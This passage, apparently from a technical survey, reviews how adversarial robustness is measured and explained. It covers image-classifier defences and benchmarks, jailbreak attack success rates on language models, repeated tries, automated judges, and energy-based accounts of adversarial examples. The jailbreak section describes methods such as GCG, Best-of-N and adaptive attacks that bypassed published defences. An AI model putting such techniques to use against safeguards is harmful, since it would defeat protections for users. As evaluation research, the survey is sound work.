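An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. In practice, each attack runs only on the images that the previous attacks failed on. A defence called sensible adversarial learning had a reported robust accuracy of 57.23%. When run separately, the four attacks left 56.64%, 35.93%, 35.41% and 61.30% of images correctly labelled. The combined figure was 34.22%, lower than any of the four, because the attacks succeeded on partly different images. On another defence, the first attack left 89.48% of images correctly labelled and the second left none.

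Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic classifiers, and for all but one they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and 30 points for eight. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test because its fixed set of attacks can miss weaknesses particular to one defence. An adaptive attack, designed for that defence, may find them.

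### What RobustBench admits and how its scores change

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test and accepts only classifiers on which the test is likely to work. An entry must have gradients that are generally not zero, always give the same output for the same image, and contain no optimisation loop. These rules exclude the three kinds of defence that Athalye and colleagues broke, although Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can sometimes improve robustness. Developers must also publish a paper and share the trained network.

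The rules do not catch everything. One admitted defence had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack cut to 18.5%. Square Attack lowered the score by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks, one of the warning signs above. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, and robust accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now gives a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks.

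RobustBench therefore lists two figures for each entry, the AutoAttack score and the lowest score from any known attack. Its CIFAR-100 table from April 2026 shows why both matter. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes an operator that is added to a trained network and removes small variations of internal values around their average. With this operator, Wang and colleagues' best network appeared to improve from 42.67% to 44.78% under AutoAttack. But the operator is flat around the average, so its gradient there is zero. When an attacker replaced it with a smooth approximation in the gradient computation, the score fell to 42.25%, below the original network's lowest score of 42.66%.

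The same happened to both MeanSparse entries in the CIFAR-10 table, which fell from 75.28% to 73.10% and from 72.08% to 68.94%, again below the networks they were built on. Results for ordinary adversarially trained networks have been much more stable. Where RobustBench lists a lower result from another attack, the difference is at most 0.13 points. AutoAttack therefore seems reliable for standard adversarial training, but much less so for defences that add unusual components.

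The tables show less about how much ordinary accuracy a network loses when it is made robust. *VanillaBench* (2026) criticises the lack of ordinary networks for comparison. The CIFAR-10 table does have one, with 94.8% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under attack, but the CIFAR-100 table has none.

### Do generated images inflate the scores?

Many of the highest-ranked networks were trained on millions of generated images. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked whether some of these images are so similar to the test images that they inflate the scores. They compared the images by their neural network features rather than pixel by pixel. The generated sets were more similar to the test set than the original training images were, and the test images that gained the most robustness had the closest generated counterparts. When they trained networks on only the generated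 images most similar to the test set, a small fraction, such as 1% of the full set, could give comparable robustness.

Pan and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks may overstate how well robustness carries over to new images. They attribute the similarity between generated images and test images to the large number of images a generator produces, and don't allege that anyone copied test images.

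A more favourable explanation may be that images resembling the test set help because they are realistic. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) reports an experiment that sorted six million generated images into ten groups by how closely they resembled real CIFAR-10 images in general. Robust accuracy was up to four points higher after training on the closest group than after training on the most distant one. A large enough generated set would also contain close matches for new photographs of the same kind, so the robustness would carry over to them.

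The 1% experiment can't separate these explanations, because the researchers used the test images to choose the training images. A better check would be to choose generated images by their similarity to one half of the test set and measure robustness on both halves. If the gain appeared only on the first half, the scores would be inflated.

### Attack success rate and repeated tries

For language models, researchers usually report an attack success rate, where lower is better for the defender. This measure has the same weakness as robust accuracy, because a low rate may only mean that the attacks were weak. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that adaptive attacks bypassed 12 published defences, with success rates above 90% for most of them, although most had near-zero rates in their original evaluations.

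The name "attack success rate" is misleading, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out. It normally gives the share of forbidden requests for which the attacker got an answer, and studies differ in how many tries they allow for each request. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

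1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 63% over 100 tries and 98% over 392. One study on a Llama 2 model reported 89% success for a method that samples answers under many settings, with 392 tries per request. It reported 31% for GCG, which uses gradients to find a string of tokens to append to the request, but GCG had only one try per request.

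The average success rate on a single try does not determine the success rate over many tries. If every request has a 1% chance of success on each try, about 63% of requests will succeed at least once in 100 tries. If one request in 100 always works and the others never do, the average is still 1%, but only 1% of requests will succeed in 100 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they raised the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. The single-try rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose, because more requests had at least a small chance of success.

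They also took 160 requests from an earlier study and sent each one to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, at a high temperature and without any jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier study had scored 88% in about 50 tries, though with a different judge. Some of the requests were also not clearly harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

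### Automated judges

Someone has to decide whether each answer is a success, and studies produce too many answers for people to read. Early studies counted any answer that did not begin with a standard refusal phrase. Most now use an automated judge, usually another language model. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For single tries, the expected measured rate is

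t·α + f·(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally safe systems, each with a true attack success rate (α) of 50%, and a judge that labels about 80% of answers from each correctly. On the first system, the judge labels 90% of successful attacks (t) and 30% of failed attacks (f) as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, t is 76% and f is 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. The difference between the measured rates comes entirely from the judge's errors.

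Repeated tries increase the effect of a judge's false positives on the measured success rate. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and its errors are independent, an attack with 100 tries per request will appear to succeed on about 63% of requests against a model that never gives a harmful answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes this problem with Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of each request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after correcting for the judge's false positives.

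Judges' error rates depend heavily on the answers they score. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. The best, JADES, breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. HarmBench, a classifier trained specifically for this task, reached 88.3% on the first set. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges did little better than chance on average, and HarmBench scored only 45% on answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to direct requests and 58% on those from a Gemma model.

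The two results are compatible. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected 6,642 human labels, but only for answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and left many answers that only looked harmful. Mu's first set included refusals, but the judges also did well on the second set, which did not, so the different models and attacks probably matter too. High agreement on a general test set therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge will work on the output of a new attack.

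Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, show how much the choice of measure can change a ranking. They sent 250 attack prompts once each to seven open-weight models and scored the answers in two ways. A rule-based judge counted an answer as a success if it had at least 50 characters and none of a list of refusal phrases. A language model, Phi-4-14B, instead judged the content as harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused. The success rates, in per cent, were:

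| Model | Rule-based judge | Content judge, harmful or partly harmful | Content judge, harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.8 | 18.4 | 0.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.6 | 62.0 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.6 | 30.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.4 | 29.2 | 1.2 |
| Gemma2-9B | 18.4 | 26.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.8 | 17.2 | 1.6 |
| Phi-4-14B | 11.2 | 20.0 | 2.8 |

Llama-3.1-8B was the most vulnerable model under the rule-based judge and the least vulnerable on the strictest count. The judge's list of refusal phrases used straight apostrophes, so it counted 49 of the model's refusals that contained curly apostrophes as successful attacks. Without those 49, the model's attack success rate falls from 40.8% to 21.2%. The content judge avoids this mistake, but Niloy and Rahaman had not yet validated it against human labels, and it was also one of the seven models under test. In a preliminary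 check, a non-expert labeller found much less harm than the content judge had.

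## Whether adversarial inputs come from the same distribution as natural data

Adversarial training uses images altered to cause errors in the network. These images can differ from natural ones in three ways. They may be unlikely under the distribution that natural images come from, they may produce unusual values inside the network, or they may have atypical energy scores, which researchers compute from the network's outputs. Testing for one of these differences doesn't show whether the others are present.

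### On and off the data manifold

Most possible arrangements of pixels look like noise. Researchers often assume that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. A picture of a printed letter, for instance, varies with the letter's font, position, size and angle, but its pixels don't vary independently. According to one common view, adversarial images fool a classifier because they lie off this surface, where the classifier had no training examples.

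Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether adversarial examples stay on the data manifold, using a dataset they had generated themselves so that the manifold was known. They took the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them. They then attacked a classifier with PGD and, for each adversarial example, searched the images this process could produce from the same letter and font for the closest one. This was almost always the original test image, so the attack had moved it almost at right angles to the manifold. They found the same on handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

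Adversarial images also exist on the manifold. Stutz and colleagues found them using generative models that turn an image into a short code and back. Their attack changed the code instead of the pixels. They used a separate model for each class so that the new image would keep its true label. These attacks removed the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover, whereas ordinary attacks added what looked like random noise.

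With more training data, test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed, except on adversarially trained networks. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are just generalisation errors, the kind any imperfect classifier makes on new images. They also suggest that adversarial training lowers accuracy because the network has to learn noise patterns that natural images never contain, in addition to its actual task. On the letters, adversarial training needed 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of ordinary training.

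The evidence that adversarial images leave the data manifold is strongest for simple images. Some background pixels of a handwritten digit are always black, so any change to them takes the image off the manifold. Photographs contain camera noise, which makes the manifold less sharply defined, and the generative models produced mostly unrealistic images when tried on photographs of faces. The experiments also allowed pixel changes of up to 0.3, nearly ten times the usual limit of 8/255.

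### Patterns that people do not notice

An image can lie off the data manifold and still contain a pattern that is correlated with the wrong class in natural images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that standard attacks work by changing such patterns.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to average zero over the data. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst permitted change for each image:

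E[ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0

Useful features that fail this second condition are non-robust. Ordinary training relies on them because they lower the loss as well as other features do. The weakly predictive inputs that adversarial training removes from a linear classifier are a simple example.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a network could learn from non-robust features alone:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on natural images.
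2. Pick a wrong target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that always sends one class to the same other class.
3. Run a targeted attack on the image with a small budget.
4. Label the altered image with the target class. To a person, it looks like the original with the wrong label.
5. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way.
6. Test it on natural images with their correct labels.

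In the random version, the target sometimes matches the true class by chance. Test accuracy, in per cent, was as follows. Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into a few broad classes.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, targets by fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Under the fixed rule, the new network reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. This rule is a stricter test than random targets because, as *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed, an attack with random targets may slightly strengthen visible features of the target class. Under the fixed rule, the visible content of an image always points to the wrong class. If every dog is labeled "frog", a network that learns what dogs look like will call natural dogs frogs. The new network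 can reach 43.7% only by learning from the small changes that the attack made, so those changes must contain patterns that also predict the class of natural images.

This also helps explain why adversarial images transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data are likely to learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the altered images. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial images.

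The main objection is that some adversarial examples contain no such patterns. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) designed an attack that fools one network while ten others still classify the image correctly. Its success rate was 98.6% on its target but 0.8% on a new network, where PGD's was 52.1%. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. A network trained on altered images from PGD reached 23.7% accuracy on natural images, while one trained on images from the new attack reached 2.5%.

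Nakkiran also built a task with no non-robust features, in which a classifier must tell nearly black images from nearly white ones. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel. But when 10% of the training labels were wrong and a network was trained until it fitted them, a change of 0.01 altered its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust after one epoch, so overfitting caused the vulnerability in this case.

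In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer and that a new network learns nothing from them, which fits their own account of transfer. Both sides therefore agree that adversarial examples have more than one cause. Fixing overfitting would not remove the ones that use predictive patterns.

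In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned how useful these patterns are. They made a non-robust set of images, containing only the features used by an ordinary classifier, and a robust set, containing only those used by an adversarially trained one. They trained networks on each set with several methods and reported accuracy as a percentage of what the same method achieved on natural images. On Tiny-ImageNet, the non-robust set gave 64.5% with ordinary labelled training, but only 7.4% with contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise altered copies of the same image, and 14.1% with a diffusion model. The robust set gave 88.0%, 77.5% and 86.1% respectively. Non-robust features seem to be shortcuts that suit training on class labels, rather than general information about what an image shows.

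### Batch statistics and the two-domain hypothesis

Adversarial images may also produce different values inside a network. This matters for batch normalisation, a standard component of convolutional networks, which rescales each internal value x:

x̂ = γ·(x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the current training batch, and γ and β are a learned scale and shift. At test time, the network uses running averages of μ and σ from training. If a batch contains two very different kinds of image, the averages may not describe either kind well.

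Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained a large convolutional network on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 16/255. When they trained it on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, it classified 20.9% of test images correctly under a targeted attack of 2,000 steps. Training on adversarial images alone raised this to 39.2%. They proposed that clean and adversarial images come from two domains, and that batch normalisation fails when it computes its statistics over a mixture of the two.

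To test this, they gave clean and adversarial images separate normalisation layers and shared all other weights. Training on both now gave 38.3% accuracy under attack using the adversarial layers, and about 79% on clean images using the clean layers. The running means and variances were also clearly larger for adversarial images. The design is hard to use as a defence because nobody knows at test time which layers an incoming image needs.

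Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, avoided this problem by aiming only for accuracy on unattacked images. Their method, AdvProp, adds an auxiliary set of normalisation layers to the network and uses them when generating an adversarial version of each clean batch. It then sends the clean batch through the main normalisation layers and the adversarial batch through the auxiliary ones, and updates the shared weights to lower the sum of the two losses. They discard the auxiliary layers after training.

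AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a leading convolutional network at the time, from 84.5% to 85.2%. Accuracy rose more on harder images, by 7.0 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult natural photographs, and by 4.8 on images with altered textures. Smaller networks gained at most 0.4 points on ImageNet. By contrast, training only on adversarial images cut the accuracy of the smaller EfficientNet-B3 from 81.7% to 78.2%. Training on adversarial images can therefore improve accuracy on natural ones, as long as the network processes the two kinds somewhat differently.

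### Two tasks instead of two domains

Separate normalisation layers have separate statistics (μ and σ), but also a separate learned scale and shift (γ and β). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, tested which of these matters. They trained a smaller convolutional network on clean and adversarial CIFAR-10 images, with these results for robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent:

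| What clean and adversarial images have separately | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.0 | 0.5 |
| Statistics | 43.0 | 10.6 |
| Scale and shift | 44.6 | 23.4 |
| Both | 46.2 | 23.1 |

A separate scale and shift gave almost the full benefit at both budgets, while separate statistics gave most of it only at the smaller one. In another test, the researchers swapped the statistics during training, so that adversarial images used those of clean images and vice versa. Robust accuracy at 16/255 barely changed, from 22.5% to 22.4%, which is hard to explain if adversarial images need their own statistics.

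Zhang and colleagues also found a flaw in the earlier comparison of running averages. Xie and Yuille had used different scale and shift parameters for clean and adversarial images, and these parameters change the values that later layers receive. With the same parameters for both, the statistics were nearly identical. In an ordinarily trained network, adversarial changes of up to 16/255 shifted the statistics about as much as random noise of the same size. But accuracy was 86.6% under the noise and 0% under the attack, so the shift in statistics can't explain why the attack fools the network.

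They propose that the network faces two tasks, accuracy on clean images and robustness, which need partly different parameters. Sharing everything except the final classification layer also gave 16.5% robust accuracy at 16/255. When every layer was shared, adding a penalty like the one in TRADES raised robust accuracy from 0.5% to 23.6% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 93.7% to 68.9%.

These results fit the two-task account better, but they don't show that clean and adversarial images have the same distribution. Two sets of images can have the same mean and variance in every channel and still differ in other ways, and researchers have built classifiers that tell clean and adversarial images apart. The experiments also used CIFAR-10, so they leave open whether these statistics matter more on ImageNet.

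### Layer normalisation and pyramid adversarial training

Transformers normally use layer normalisation, which computes the mean and variance separately for each token's vector. A clean image therefore can't affect the statistics of an adversarial image in the same batch, and AdvProp's auxiliary batch statistics have no direct equivalent in a standard ViT. But clean and adversarial images still share the learned scale and shift and all the other weights, so if Zhang and colleagues are right, a Transformer still has to balance two tasks.

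Results from convolutional networks suggest that avoiding batch statistics isn't always enough. Xie and Yuille present group normalisation, which also treats each image separately, as an alternative to separate layers. But *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that instance normalisation, another per-image method, helped only a little. A network designed to work without normalisation layers did better. Its clean accuracy on ImageNet was 74.1%, compared with 59.3% for adversarial training with batch normalisation, and its accuracy under PGD was 23.6%, compared with 13.6%. The design also rescales the weights, so the gain may not come only from removing the batch statistics.

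Herrmann and colleagues adapted the idea behind AdvProp to ViTs in 2022. Their pyramid adversarial training alters images at several scales, from single pixels to large blocks, and allows larger changes at the coarser scales. The ViT trains on clean and adversarial images together, with the same settings for dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The method raised the ImageNet accuracy of a ViT-B by 1.82 percentage points and also improved results on corrupted and unusual images. A ViT can therefore benefit from adversarial images without separate normalisation layers.

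The changes need not be specific to each image. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) describes a version of pyramid training that learns one set of changes for all images and reuses gradients from the weight update. In one comparison, it raised accuracy from 72.9% to 74.9% in 26.6 hours of training, while one-step pyramid training with separate changes for each image reached 73.5% in 36.5 hours. With a stronger baseline of 79.8%, the shared changes added only 0.3 to 0.4 points. The benefit seems to come largely from varying the training data, which is a different aim from resisting an attacker who tailors changes to each image.

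### How much of image space a class fills

Natural images of a class may occupy few dimensions while the images that a network assigns to that class occupy many. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose that this mismatch causes adversarial examples. For each class, they consider the set of all images that the network assigns to the class with probability above 0.9. If this set extends in nearly every direction, then almost any image is close to it, and a small change can move the image into the set.

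They sampled the set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network's confidence was high enough. They estimated the set's dimension with the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance of the samples along one of their principal directions. Equal variance in ten directions and none elsewhere gives a ratio of 10. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2 rather than 3, because one direction has most of the variance.

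The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but about 10 for natural images of a class. CLIP, which matches images with text, had a similar gap when its image encoder was a ViT. Its ratio exceeded 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, even when the text was a string of random letters.

Salvatore and colleagues' hypothesis predicts that more robust networks will have lower-dimensional sets. They tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found that as robust accuracy rose, the ratio fell, reaching about 250 for the most robust networks, and the distance from random noise to the set grew. Most samples still looked like noise, but some from the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks were recognisable, such as a deer from a class with a ratio of 80.

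A simplified calculation shows why dimension could matter. If the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D, the average squared distance from a random point to it includes a term (D − d)/6. For D = 3,072, this term falls from 510 at d = 10 to 2 at d = 3,060. A second term depends on the ellipsoid's size. For the sizes the researchers chose, the total at full dimension is about 50, which corresponds to a distance of about 7. This is four times the largest L2 change that a budget of 8/255 permits. The calculation shows that the set gets closer as its dimension increases, but it doesn't show that the set gets close enough for an attacker to reach.

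Part of the measured correlation may instead arise because robust networks are harder to fool. Random noise varies almost equally in every direction, which gives it a high ratio. An ordinary network confidently assigns noise to a class after only a small change, so the samples stay near their random starting points and the ratio stays high. A robust network needs larger changes, which can push the samples towards shared patterns and lower the ratio.

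The comparison with people has a similar weakness, because the figure of about 10 dimensions describes natural photographs, not every image a person would recognise. People would still see a cat in a photograph covered with faint random noise, which can vary in all 3,072 dimensions. But ordinary networks also confidently assign a class to images that look like pure noise to people and are nothing like the training data, and this finding doesn't depend on how anyone counts dimensions.

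## Why models rate adversarial inputs as in-distribution

A classifier can score an adversarial image as more typical than natural images even when the image lies off the data manifold. Researchers have found this mainly in networks without adversarial training, using untargeted attacks that raise the cross-entropy loss. The cross-entropy loss itself explains much of the effect.

### Two energies from one set of outputs

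A classifier computes one output f(x)[k] for each class k, and the softmax function turns these outputs into class probabilities. Grathwohl, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, used the same outputs to define a probability distribution over the images themselves. Energy-based models give an input with energy E a density of exp(−E)/Z, where the constant Z makes the total probability one. Low energy therefore means high probability. A classifier has two such energies:

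joint energy: E(x, y) = −f(x)[y]

marginal energy: E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(f(x)[k])

Joint energy is low when the image fits class y. Marginal energy is low when the model treats the image as typical, whatever its class. With K classes, marginal energy lies between the negative of the largest output and log K below that. For ten classes, log K is only about 2.3, so the model treats any image with one very large output as typical.

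The cross-entropy loss is minus the log of the correct class's probability:

J(x, y) = −log [ exp(f(x)[y]) / Σₖ exp(f(x)[k]) ] = −f(x)[y] + log Σₖ exp(f(x)[k]) = E(x, y) − E(x)

So the loss is the joint energy minus the marginal energy. Suppose that a classifier has three classes, the first is correct, and an untargeted attack changes the outputs as follows:

| | Original image | Altered image |
|---|---|---|
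| Outputs | (6, 1, 0) | (4, 9, 0) |
| Joint energy of class 1 | −6 | −4 |
| Marginal energy | −6.01 | −9.01 |
| Loss | 0.01 | 5.01 |

The loss rises by 5 because the joint energy rises by 2 and the marginal energy falls by 3. Z is the same for both images, so the model's density is about 20 times (e³) as high for the altered image as for the original.

An untargeted attack follows a gradient with the same two parts, one raising the joint energy and the other lowering the marginal energy. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class, so its gradient pushes that class's joint energy down and the marginal energy up. For example, an attack aimed at class 2 might change the logits from (6, 1, 0) to (0.5, 4, −1). The joint energy of class 2 then falls from −1 to −4, while the marginal energy rises from −6.01 to −4.04.

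These are tendencies, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two energies. An untargeted attack can raise the marginal energy at first. Suppose the outputs start at (6, 1, 0), and the attack lowers the output for class 1 and raises the output for class 2 by equal amounts. The marginal energy rises from −6.01 to −4.21 when both outputs are 3.5, and it falls below its original value only when the output for class 2 exceeds 6. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes would therefore leave the image less typical to the model. But cross-entropy keeps growing after that point. Once class 2 dominates, each one-point increase in its output adds almost a full point to the loss, so an attack with steps remaining keeps lowering the marginal energy.

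### What different attacks do to the energies

*Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models* (Beadini and Masi, 2023) reports this effect for untargeted PGD attacks on ordinary networks. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, adversarial images had much lower marginal energies than natural ones, with almost no overlap. More PGD steps lowered the energies further.

Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, compared more attacks on an ordinary convolutional network, WideResNet-28-10, using the CIFAR-10 test images. Most of the attacks had a budget of 8/255. The results depended on the attack's goal and loss:

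| Attack | Marginal energy compared with natural images |
|---|---|
| PGD on cross-entropy | Much lower, almost no overlap |
| PGD on KL divergence, as in TRADES | Much lower |
| APGD on cross-entropy | Much lower for nearly all images |
| APGD on the loss that ignores scale | Nearly the same |
| Carlini-Wagner | Nearly the same |
| Square Attack | Nearly the same |
| Targeted APGD | Higher |
| FAB | Higher |

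The Carlini-Wagner attack targets the difference between the correct class's output and the highest output among the wrong classes. As with the scale-invariant loss, making all the outputs larger doesn't help the attack. Square Attack only needs to change the label. FAB makes its changes as small as possible, so it stops near the decision boundary, which should leave the marginal energy slightly higher.

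PGD on the KL divergence lowered marginal energy about as much as PGD on cross-entropy, but the network still classified about 30% of the images correctly after the KL attack. The KL attack ignores the label, and for some images it raised the output of the correct class. An attack can therefore make an image more typical under the model without making it adversarial.

A follow-up by Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models* (2025), extended the comparison to an ordinary ImageNet network. The one-step attack FGSM broke the pattern for cross-entropy attacks by raising the marginal energy. The researchers suggest that a single step only roughly approximates the maximum loss. If so, FGSM may often stop where the correct and wrong outputs are close together, which is where marginal energy is highest in the example above.

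### Low energy is a side effect

Beadini and Masi used this effect to build a detector that flags any input with marginal energy below a threshold. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, it detected 98.4% of PGD images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of natural ones. For APGD, it detected 85.5% of the attacked images and wrongly flagged 1.2% of natural ones. On Imagenette, doubling the budget to 16/255 raised the detection rate for PGD images from 98.2% to 99.6%.

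Energy-based filters for unfamiliar inputs normally reject inputs with high energy, so they would let these adversarial images through. The detector instead rejects inputs with unusually low energy. Its success means that "in-distribution" is a loose description, because the model assigns higher probability to low-energy images, but natural images rarely have energies as low as these.

An attacker who knows about the detector can avoid it. Beadini and Masi changed PGD to maximise the loss plus 1.2 times the marginal energy. Because the loss already subtracts the marginal energy once, the new objective is

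E(x′, y) − E(x′) + 1.2·E(x′) = E(x′, y) + 0.2·E(x′)

The attack now slightly favored high marginal energy instead of low. Its images had energies that largely overlapped with those of natural images, but the network's accuracy still dropped to 0% after a few steps.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, had already tested an attack whose objective is to raise the joint energy, with no term for the marginal energy. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it cut accuracy from 94.39% to 0.11%, compared with 0.12% for the usual attack. Fooling a network therefore doesn't require low marginal energy, which is a by-product of maximising cross-entropy and can't be the general reason adversarial examples exist.

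### How adversarial training brings the energies together

In adversarial training, the inner attack raises E(x′, y) − E(x′), the adversarial image's joint energy minus its marginal energy. The weight update then lowers this difference, so it tends to lower the joint energy and raise the marginal energy, reversing the attack's effect.

In the invented case, training might change the outputs for the adversarial image from (4, 9, 0) to (5, 2, 0). The joint energy then falls from −4 to −5, the marginal energy rises from −9.01 to −5.05, and the loss drops from 5.01 to 0.05. The energy gap is the marginal energy of the natural image minus that of its adversarial version. If the natural image keeps its outputs, the gap falls from 3.00 to −0.95, so the adversarial image goes from more typical than the natural one to slightly less typical.

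In 2024, Mirza and colleagues measured the energy gap between natural CIFAR-10 test images and their adversarial versions for eight defended networks. The networks' robust accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 49.25% for plain adversarial training to 70.69% for the network that Wang and colleagues trained on generated images. In networks with higher robust accuracy, the gaps were closer to zero and varied less between images. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trend on CIFAR-10, but doesn't specify whether its figures are for joint or marginal energy. The average energy difference between a natural image and its adversarial version was 10.18 for an ordinary network, 1.46 after PGD training and 1.01 after TRADES.

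Part of this correlation follows from the definition of marginal energy, which can't change by more than the largest change in any single output. Any method that stabilises a network's outputs against attack will therefore also shrink the gap.

A small gap doesn't guarantee robustness, though. If an attack changes the outputs from (6, 1, 0) to (1, 6, 0), the marginal energy stays the same but the label is wrong. A network can also have a smaller gap just because its outputs are smaller. Dividing all the outputs in the first example by ten shrinks the gap from 3.00 to 0.23 without changing any labels.

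In practice, the gap can also be small without better robustness. MAIL-AT, a form of adversarial training that gives less weight to images the network already classifies by a wide margin, keeps the average gap near zero. In the 2025 study by Mirza and colleagues, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD from 49.0% to 53.4% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.4% to 42.6%.

### The energy gap during overfitting

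Mirza and colleagues (2024) also tracked the gap in marginal energy between natural and adversarial training images while they trained a network against PGD. They divide training into three phases. In the first two, natural and adversarial images have similar marginal energies. In the third, the gap falls steeply below zero while the error on adversarial test images rises, which is known as robust overfitting. The model then rates adversarial training images as less typical than the originals, whereas an ordinary network rates PGD images as more typical.

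The loss does little to stop this. Suppose a network has learned a training image so well that its outputs are (15, 0, 0), and an attack changes them to (12, 0, 0). The gap is −3, but the loss is nearly zero in both cases, so training has almost nothing to correct. Mirza and colleagues found that the largest shifts occurred on images with low marginal energy, whose adversarial versions had losses close to zero. The energies of training images also kept falling after the network had fitted them.

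The gap stayed nearly constant during training with TRADES. To explain this, Mirza and colleagues rewrote the KL divergence in the TRADES loss in terms of energies:

KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) = Σₖ p(k|x)·[E(x′, k) − E(x, k)] + E(x) − E(x′)

The last two terms are the energy gap. The paper argues that TRADES aligns the two energies by using the natural image's energy as a fixed reference, which plain adversarial training lacks. But the sum over classes can cancel the gap. For example, the outputs (3, 1, 0) and (5, 3, 2) give identical probabilities, so their KL divergence is zero even though their marginal energies differ by 2. The formula therefore allows TRADES to leave a gap, and the measured curve is better evidence that TRADES keeps the energies close.

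Catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse of one-step training, has the opposite energy pattern. In 2025, Mirza and colleagues found that the gap rises sharply at the collapse because natural images then have much higher marginal energy than their FGSM versions. Monitoring the gap for changes in either direction could therefore warn of both kinds of overfitting.

Earlier researchers had linked the collapse to "abnormal" adversarial examples, images on which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. Mirza and colleagues conclude that these examples are a symptom of distorted decision boundaries, not the cause of the collapse. Abnormal examples appeared throughout training. Those from early epochs had low energy and low loss, but just before the collapse, some appeared with high energy and high loss. Adding a term to the inner attack that favours high marginal energy prevented the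 collapse. With a weaker version of the term, the network produced far fewer abnormal examples but still collapsed, so their number did not determine whether it would collapse.

### Training methods based on energy

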